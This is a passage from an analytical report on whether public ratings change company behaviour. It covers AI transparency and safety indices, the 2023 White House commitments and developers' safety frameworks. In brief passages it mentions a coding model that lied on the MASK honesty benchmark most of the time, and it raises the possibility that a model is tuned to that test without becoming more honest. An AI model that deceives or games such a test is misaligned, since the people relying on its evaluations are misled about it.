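The companies could also have improved their test results without fixing the wider problem. The researchers did not give them the test photographs, but the published study gave enough detail for a company to rebuild the set. In IBM's own version of the test, its program misjudged 3.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, compared with 17 per cent in the follow-up. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the answers in which the program was at least 99 per cent confident.

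Improvement on one task also did not mean that disparities had disappeared from others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. IBM also caused a new harm when it tried to improve its data by building a more diverse collection from Flickr photographs of people who had not consented to this use.

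### How companies in other industries respond to ratings

Environmental ratings provide a much larger sample. KLD Research & Analytics, an American agency, rated large companies for socially conscious investors. Researchers could compare its ratings with the emissions that companies must report to the government.

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, predicted that companies with poor ratings would be especially likely to respond, particularly if they could improve cheaply or had more to gain. According to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth, companies with poor ratings later cut toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or no rating. The ratings may not explain all of that difference, since dirtier companies often have more cheap ways left to cut emissions. But the prediction fits Gender Shades, where the named companies had a cheap fix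 and an obvious commercial reason to use it.

Ratings can also affect a company's competitors. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that rated companies cut emissions further when the agency had also rated their peers, and that rated peers could influence companies without a rating. Scoring several competitors at once may therefore achieve more than scoring one. However, a comparison with unscored companies would miss part of the effect, as with the coal-ash programme.

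A rating can have the opposite of its intended effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study by Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos of companies that KLD rated as generous for giving at least 1.5 per cent of their pre-tax profits to charity. These companies then cut their giving by about a quarter, while companies below that threshold did not increase theirs. Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers feared investors would see the rating as a sign of overspending. The generous companies had given more for many years before the ratings began, so the cut was probably not just a return to normal after an unusual year.

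Investors in a frontier developer might likewise take a high safety grade as a sign that it is falling behind its rivals. Scores seem most likely to change a company's behaviour when the people it depends on want what the scorer rewards. Few buyers of face-analysis software wanted it to misclassify women, but many customers and investors want the next AI model as soon as possible.

The rating also has to measure the right thing. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that companies with more KLD "concerns" later had slightly more pollution and more violations. KLD's "strengths" did not accurately predict either. An outside scorer may therefore be better at identifying bad performers than good ones.

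### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their main AI model. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check each developer against 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses how much computing power it used for training, and award a point for each one it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first three editions differed.

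| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that submitted a report | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators kept from the previous edition | n/a | 100 | 9 |

These averages look like a great improvement followed by a collapse, but the researchers changed their method both times.

The Transparency Index kept the same indicators from 2023 to 2024 but changed how it collected information. For the first edition, its researchers searched for public documents themselves. For the second, they asked each company to write a report covering all 100 indicators, which could include information the company had never published. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise.

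The index almost certainly caused most of that disclosure, because the companies wrote the reports for it. Some companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, while others earned points by explaining that they did not use human labour to create training data. The effect was narrow, because disclosing an existing practice makes a company more transparent without making its model safer.

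The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators and altered 36 others, making several of them stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop from 58. Other companies left the index after 2024, which also affects the comparison.

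The next table covers only the six companies that the index scored in every edition, so newcomers don't affect the comparison. The scores come from the paper and the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

| Company | Rank among the six, 2023 | Rank among the six, 2025 | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 5 | 1 | Down by less than 10 |
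| Anthropic | 4 | 2 | −5 |
| Google | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| Amazon | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 5 | −14 |
| Meta | 1 | 6 | −29 |

All six companies scored lower in 2025, by about 10 points on average. Stricter indicators could explain a drop of a few points across the group, but they are less likely to explain why Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only 2. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) cites specific changes in what companies published. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google released the documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

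AI21 Labs, the most transparent of the six in 2025, also stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, all of which it had disclosed in 2024. Examples like these are better evidence of a decline than the averages because they compare the same disclosure in different years. But IBM and Writer, both first scored in 2024, raised their scores significantly, and IBM's 95 is the highest in the index's history.

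Scores also depend on whether companies cooperate with the researchers. In 2025 the researchers sent every company a draft score, and the companies' replies and corrections raised the average by nearly 10 points. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves. For the six companies that submitted no report, they also used an AI agent, which found relevant information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. Part of Mistral's 37-point fall may therefore have happened because it stopped helping the researchers, not because it withdrew information. The researchers could separate changes in disclosure from changes in the test by scoring the companies' 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators.

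The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. One company said that it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said that its team was too busy. The researchers still scored six important developers that had not agreed to submit a report, but Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and received no score. A company can therefore sometimes avoid a public score by declining, even though the scorer does not need its permission.

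Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues think large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. This is consistent with Chatterji and Toffel's finding that poor ratings have the most effect. However, five similar companies might score alike for other reasons.

The index may have had more influence through legislation. Wan and colleagues say the 2023 edition contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. If so, it may have changed the behaviour of companies that did not care about their scores.

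### Whether scores reward paperwork

EleutherAI, a research group that releases open AI models, objected in 2023 that the Transparency Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48 out of 100, although in EleutherAI's view the company had disclosed nothing important about how it built the model. Only 3 of the 100 points were reserved for developers that let outsiders download their models and examine their training data. EleutherAI warned that a company could raise its score by hiring people to write about every indicator, without changing anything else. This would be a form of symbolic adoption.

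EleutherAI's response came from people with a stake in the index's scores. They had worked on an open model called BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions involved in it, and they thought its score was far too low. But some of their complaints were clearly fair. More than ten indicators made little sense for a free research model. For instance, BLOOM-Z lost points because its makers did not disclose how many people it affected. They could not know this, since anyone could download and run the model.

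"The Foundation Model Transparency Index" itself warned in 2023 that companies could game the index. The index's creators told EleutherAI that a developer could earn points on six indicators by releasing its model for download. EleutherAI replied that GPT-4, which the public cannot download, had received five of those six points.

In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues partly concede the objection, saying that earlier editions gave points for useless disclosures, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". A developer must now list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have, and must publish the code and prompts for its tests if it claims that outsiders can reproduce them. Under the new indicators, Amazon, Google and OpenAI received no points for basic information about their models.

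The stricter indicators give developers less credit for vague documents, but they do not measure whether the practices a developer describes are any good. A developer gets the same point for disclosing its risk thresholds whether those thresholds are strict or lax. Disclosure is still valuable, because auditors and researchers need the information to look for problems. But the score is a much weaker proxy for safer systems than the error rates in Gender Shades.

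### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index tries to grade safety practices themselves, although it too depends heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, publishes it. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fourth edition, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

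FLI's staff gather evidence from company documents, news reports, outside safety tests and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator. FLI converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

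The next table compares these results with Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
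| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Only Meta improved, but the changes in the top three companies' scores are too small to mean much. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03. A new reviewer joined the panel for the summer edition, and that alone could have had a larger effect. If one of five reviewers were replaced by someone who graded a company half a point lower, the company's average would fall by 0.1, which is more than the change at any of the top three companies. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagree. It could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

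The larger falls at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to attribute to chance, but they may partly be due to FLI having less information. In 2026, xAI did not answer FLI's survey, for the first time since the index began. Sixteen of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing policies, which are part of the governance domain, and xAI's grade in that domain fell from D to F. FLI acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

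The AI Safety Index's indicators changed less than the Transparency Index's did. FLI kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on military use and major safety incidents. However, reviewers may reasonably expect more of a company as its models become more dangerous, so a developer could receive a lower grade even if its practices stayed the same. That grade would be a fair judgement of the risk, but it would not mean that the company had become more careless.

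Some indicators also reflect FLI's own views. Companies score better if they answer FLI's survey or endorse a 2025 FLI statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. People who disagree with that policy have a reason to discount part of the grade. Scorers can avoid this problem by assessing companies against their own promises, as researchers did with the 2023 White House commitments.

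### Whether the AI Safety Index changes what companies do

Companies' clearest response to the index is to answer its survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), FLI's announcement of the winter edition, presents the participation of five leading companies as a win for transparency. In 2026, five of the nine companies answered, and FLI published their full responses. As with the 2024 transparency reports, companies wrote these answers for the scorer, so any new information in them is very probably an effect of the index.

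It is harder to link changes in safety practices to the index. The summer report credits Google DeepMind with extending its safety framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the internal use of models, and Meta with describing in more detail how it identifies risks. But it also says that companies were publishing and updating their frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. The law explains these changes at least as well as the grades do. A convincing case would need evidence like that for Gender Shades, where outsiders measured a fault, the company fixed it soon afterwards, and the company itself linked the fix to the measurement.

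Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the index's four highest-ranked companies, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework still rose from C+ to B− between the two editions. The grades were evidently not enough to make the four companies keep these commitments, though the companies might have retreated further without public scrutiny.

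A plausible explanation, following Chatterji and Toffel's reasoning, is that companies should respond first where improvement is cheap. A developer can answer a survey or publish a longer document at little expense. If it paused, it could lose its lead over competitors, and nobody has shown that getting a C instead of a B drives away many customers. The face-analysis companies didn't have this conflict, because the change that improved their score also improved their product.

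An evaluator could learn more from companies that are added to the index late. FLI first graded Mistral in 2026, but reviewers could apply the same criteria to documents Mistral published in earlier years. They could see whether Mistral was already improving before FLI graded it, and whether it improved faster afterwards. One company would prove little, but FLI plans to add others, which would provide more comparisons.

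FLI could also run a randomised trial with its recommendations, even though it grades only nine companies. Its staff would write a long list of possible improvements for each company, publish a random half and keep the other half sealed. They would have to publish anything urgent straight away and randomise only the rest. A year later, assessors who had not seen the published half would check which improvements each company had made. If companies adopted 40 per cent of the published recommendations and 20 per cent of the sealed ones, FLI would need about 80 of each, or about 18 in total per company, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. The trial would test whether companies follow published advice, not whether the grades influence them.

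## The 2023 White House commitments: scoring sixteen companies

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies later made essentially the same ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, scores all sixteen companies against criteria based on these commitments, which the companies had accepted themselves. The scores are a fairly good measure of what the companies were willing to document, but they don't measure how much the commitments changed what the companies did.

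### What the companies promised

The first seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed alone in July 2024. According to the original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

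1. have their own staff and outside experts "red-team" their models, meaning attack them to find dangerous abilities and other faults;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that anyone who steals a model needs to run it;
4. reward outsiders who find and report faults;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
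6. publish their models' abilities, limitations and suitable uses;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

The text sets no minimum for any of this. Under the seventh commitment, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which many different actions could satisfy. Fortune (2023) pointed out that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

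The July commitments were also narrow in scope. Those about particular models cover only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time, so a company that never built one could keep several of its promises without doing anything. For the second round, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

### How a promise became a score

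Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording. For each indicator, a company received one point if its own public documents showed that it had done what was required, and zero otherwise. The researchers searched documents available by the end of 2024, including technical reports, policies and blog posts. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. The method follows that of the 2023 Transparency Index, which Klyman and Bommasani helped create.

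One indicator comes from the promise to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company had to describe access controls that applied specifically to weights. OpenAI earned it by describing a system that manages access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Inflection received zero because it mentioned only limits on access to data and code. Cohere also received zero, because it had restricted its cloud infrastructure and "other sensitive tools" to employees who needed them, but the researchers did not accept this as specific protection for weights.

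Google received the point for limiting access to necessary personnel. The published justification does not mention weights, so it is hard to see why Google passed and Cohere failed. The point raised Google's score for weight security from 0 to 33 per cent but added only 3 percentage points to its overall score.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. That is roughly halfway between perfect agreement and the 50 per cent or so expected if each had awarded half the points at random. All four researchers then settled the other 117 scores by discussion. They published a reason for every score, so outsiders can find doubtful cases like Google's. Because the two scorers initially disagreed on so many scores, a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

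### The results

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 4 points (13.3 per cent), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The table gives the share of available points that companies earned for each commitment, calculated from the published scores. Apple appears only in the last column.

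| Commitment | July 2023 signers | September 2023 signers | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 75% | 38% | 53% |
| Weight security | 38% | 13% | 23% |
| Rewards for outside reports | 71% | 6% | 34% |
| Watermarking | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 76% | 61% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 71% | 41% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% | 35% |
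| All indicators | 69% | 45% | 53% |

The first preprint gave an overall average of 52 per cent. It put weight security at 17 per cent, with eleven companies at zero, and the final version's abstract still has those two figures. The final table has 23 per cent and ten companies at zero, because the researchers gave Palantir all three security points on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models. The other fifteen companies average 18 per cent, so the older figure of 17 per cent is the better guide to what companies disclosed.

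Automatic points raised the watermarking score much more. Eight of the sixteen companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, so they automatically received full marks. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, which is still the highest score for any commitment. In total, 35 of the 256 points earned were automatic. Leaving out the indicators that did not apply lowers the overall score from 53 to about 50 per cent.

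The score for outside reports is too low for a different reason. Companies promised either to reward people who report faults in their AI systems or to add those systems to an existing reward scheme. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company that kept its promise by doing just one could score only 50 per cent. If either option is enough, eight of the sixteen companies kept the promise, including all seven July signers but only Adobe among the September signers.

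### Why the July signers scored higher

The July signers had two more months to publish evidence, but that can hardly explain a gap of 24 percentage points, because both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. That would be a selection effect, since the White House had approached the leading developers first.

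Inflection's score supports this explanation, though one company is limited evidence. Inflection signed in July but scored 36.7 per cent, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, so signing early evidently did not guarantee a high score. The other six July signers, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74.4 per cent.

Forum membership also earned points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators, which together are worth 6.7 percentage points of a company's overall score. The six members scored about 34 points higher than the other ten companies, so this explains at most a fifth of the gap.

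### Unkept promises and undisclosed ones

A zero can mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise without publishing the evidence. Only the sixth commitment clearly required companies to publish what they had done. If a company did the work in private, its score understates how well it kept its commitments.

This error is probably largest for weight security. A detailed description of a company's defences could help someone steal its model weights, so even a careful developer has a reason to say little. The low score is good evidence that the public cannot check whether companies kept this promise, but weak evidence that they left their models unprotected. At least one developer had published evidence for each of the three security indicators, so some companies could probably disclose more without much risk.

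Silence about rewards for outside reports is stronger evidence that a company did not act, because a company that offers money for finding faults has to publicise the offer, or few people will look. The eight companies with no points for this commitment therefore probably had no suitable scheme, unless they ran one by invitation only. Cohere had an invitation-only scheme, but the researchers found too little information about it to award a point.

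Outsiders can sometimes find out whether a company ran a test by asking it. The commitments list a model's ability to copy itself among the dangers that red-teaming should cover, and the researchers found no evidence that Meta tested for this. When Transformer asked Meta about it in 2024 for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a spokesperson confirmed that the company did not run that specific test. Meta said it did test for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

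The scores can also overstate conformity, because the researchers accepted companies' documents as accurate and gave credit for fairly small steps. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI received full marks for rewarding outside reports, but Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that its scheme excluded problems with its models, which were the subject of the commitment. He also said that the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied but left out important problems, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards.

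Public documents are also a poor guide to how well a company did the work. OpenAI scored 100 per cent for red-teaming, based on the report it published with its o1 model. A whistleblower told the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed the internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. This is one person's account of a different model, so it does not prove the score wrong. But the scoring rules excluded evidence of this kind, and a company can earn the same point for a rushed test as for a thorough one.

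### What the scores cannot show about the commitments' effect

Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, after they had signed, so nobody knows how they would have scored before signing. When the first seven companies signed, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* said that they might already be following most of the commitments.

Some of the evidence behind the scores predates the commitments. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children with a task force announced in 2019, and both of Meta's points for helping with society's greatest challenges rest on projects from 2022. The 2023 commitments cannot have caused any of these, so crediting them with the full 53 per cent would overstate their effect.

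An evaluator could estimate the missing baseline by applying the same 30 indicators to archived documents from before the commitments. Companies that expected to sign may have started work early, so the documents should probably date from before May 2023, when the White House called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss AI risks. The evaluator would also have to separate new practices from old ones that companies had only recently begun to document.

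The study also has no comparison group of similar companies that did not sign, so an evaluator could credit the commitments with changes that would have happened anyway. Adding non-signers would help, but if they had copied the signers, the commitments' effect would look smaller than it was.

Few non-signers are suitable for comparison. Mistral and xAI are candidates, but both signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so a clean comparison would have to end then. The September signers could serve as a comparison group for the July signers, but only for the two months before they joined. That is probably too short for a company to build a testing programme, let alone publish evidence of one.

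### Whether companies kept the promises that paid

The scores somewhat support the suspicion that companies kept the promises that suited them commercially. The best evidence is within the public-reporting commitment, where every indicator requires publication, so companies can less easily use secrecy to excuse a low score. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Fifteen listed uses that they prohibited or advised against, which may protect them if a customer misuses the product. Only five published safety evaluations covering severe risks such as help with biological weapons.

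Information sharing follows a similar pattern. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. Joining a consortium takes little effort and looks good, whereas giving a government access to a model takes staff time and may reveal faults.

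Weight security does not fit this explanation. The commitments describe unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", and companies have a commercial interest in keeping rivals from stealing them. If companies simply kept the commitments that were profitable, this one should have scored among the highest, but it scored the lowest. The most likely reason is that companies benefit from protecting their weights but not from describing how they do it. The scores therefore fit the narrower claim that companies published evidence when doing so took little effort or was useful to them. It is harder to tell whether they also skipped unprofitable work.

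Factors other than cost and profit may also explain the scores. Companies earned only 35 per cent of the points for the eighth commitment, to help with society's greatest challenges, even though it offers good publicity and few obvious drawbacks. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, partly because the researchers required a lasting programme that covered the technology's nature, abilities, limitations and impact. Some low scores may reflect a strict criterion more than a company's reluctance.

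### What the companies say changed

In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven companies that signed in July 2023 what they had done about each commitment, and all except Inflection replied. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear what the commitments had changed.

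Several companies have also published their own progress reports, some of which outsiders can check more fully than others. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones. It received no points for them because it did not explain what risks the internal exercises covered or how the external ones worked. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information. The researchers disagreed because the promise would add nothing if ordinary publication were enough, but they gave Meta credit for joining the Frontier Model Forum.

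Anthropic's report is easier to use because it lists each commitment beside the actions that Anthropic says fulfil it. Readers can look for evidence of each action, but they can't tell which ones Anthropic would have taken anyway. The company has little reason to disclose this and may not know it.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly to explain what they did differently because of it. The report would be more convincing if it included dated evidence from before the company signed, such as its existing test plans and security budget. Outsiders could then at least see which practices were new. This check would be equally useful for the voluntary accord of September 2026.

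## The Seoul commitments and developers' safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments were more specific than the 2023 White House commitments, which let each company decide what evidence to publish. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. Outsiders can in principle compare a published framework with what the developer later does.

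### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, to test how close its models were to those thresholds, and to describe its response if a model reached one. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, and to explain publicly why it made any later changes to its approach.

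The governments asked for thresholds but did not set any. Each developer writes its own standard, deciding which dangers it covers, how much danger is too much and which tests to run. The companies agreed to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but no outsider has to approve the standard. A company could keep the promise by setting a threshold that its models will not reach for years.

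Anthropic's framework, the first of its kind, has an if-then form that many others share. One rule required Anthropic to add protections called ASL-3 if a model might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic 2026). These protections include stronger security against model theft and filters that block dangerous content. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks differ in how often developers test, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and whether they promise to delete a dangerous model's weights or only to pause development.

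Four more companies signed after the summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

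The Seoul commitments did not cause all twelve frameworks. Anthropic published its own in September 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. The deadline probably mattered for the other nine, most clearly for xAI, which published a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes this draft as largely placeholders and says that a more complete version followed only in August. A company writing a policy for its own use would have had little reason to publish placeholders on that date. The deadline evidently got xAI to publish something, which is a weaker effect than changing how it handles risk.

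### Why outsiders can rarely test conformity

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds, what safeguards it will use, and who makes and checks the decisions. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it does not mention and 100 per cent if it meets the highest possible standard. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for two of these four areas.

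| Developer | Overall | Safeguards | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |

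The median score is 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and the field is young, so low scores were to be expected. But a developer that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54 per cent, so the difficulty of writing better provisions doesn't fully explain the low scores. Some of those provisions may have been easy to promise, though. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider leaders in model capability, and such a company may never build a model that triggers its own rules.

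Like the Transparency Index, the scores measure what a developer has written down, not how careful its staff are or how strict its thresholds are. All six researchers worked at SaferAI during the study, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish a reason for every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

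The frameworks' wording is a bigger problem for an evaluator. Outsiders can test whether a developer conforms only if the framework sets a condition that they could see the developer fail to meet. Naver's first framework set a goal of testing its systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, which anyone with the dates and performance figures could check. But xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable", so it would conform whether it shut the system down or left it running. Stelling and colleagues found that every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify.

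A rule that sounds firm can also depend on a judgement that only the developer makes. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google said was the underlying model. Google first told the Midas Project, a group that monitors companies' safety policies, that the older model's evaluations applied. It later said it had run additional evaluations but did not describe them. Most people would call that increase in score material, but Google's framework gives nobody else the authority to decide.

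xAI did publish one rule that was easy to test. Its August 2025 framework set a limit on dishonesty: a model had to lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just inside the limit at 49 per cent. The limit may have led xAI to make that model more honest, or to improve its score on this particular test. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable, so outsiders can no longer run the check.

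### How developers change their frameworks

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers tell readers about changes like this one. Seven of the twelve developers had published more than one version of their framework. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 old and new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the developer was bound, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

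For eight of the twelve revisions, the developer published an account of the changes, such as a list or a blog post. Zhu checked whether someone reading only that account would learn of each material change.

| What the developer's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What changed and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its general type, but not how it changed | 134 | 34% |
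| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |
| All material changes | 392 | 100% |

The "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. Under the strict reading, a change that the account only partly identifies also counts as silent:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

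Google DeepMind, for instance, had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research to about twice its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the number and wrote "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. It weakened this promise to a clause that leaves outside evaluation to its discretion, and omitted the change from its published list of twelve changes. Meta, by contrast, openly listed one of its largest changes, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models. The other four revisions were by xAI, which published no account of any of them. That appears to break its promise in Seoul to explain changes publicly.

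Zhu also found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75 per cent, weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Counting the 173 new commitments as changes lowers that share to about 48 per cent. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because new commitments may be less demanding than the ones they replace. The 75 per cent does show that when developers revise existing commitments, they are more likely to loosen them than to tighten them.

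Under the strict reading, developers failed to fully identify 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Developers thus seem about equally likely to mention the subject of a change in either direction, but less likely to make clear that they have loosened a commitment than that they have tightened one.

These percentages depend on coding done mainly by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which is one of the seven developers under study. After Claude's first round, Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of 45 others. Zhu re-examined 249 rows after new runs by Claude differed from many of the results. This review and a final check lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their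 agreement with Zhu on whether a developer had announced a change was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. No second person coded the documents independently, and coders with no connection to Anthropic would make the results more convincing. The strict rate is a reasonable estimate, but the lenient one could easily change again.

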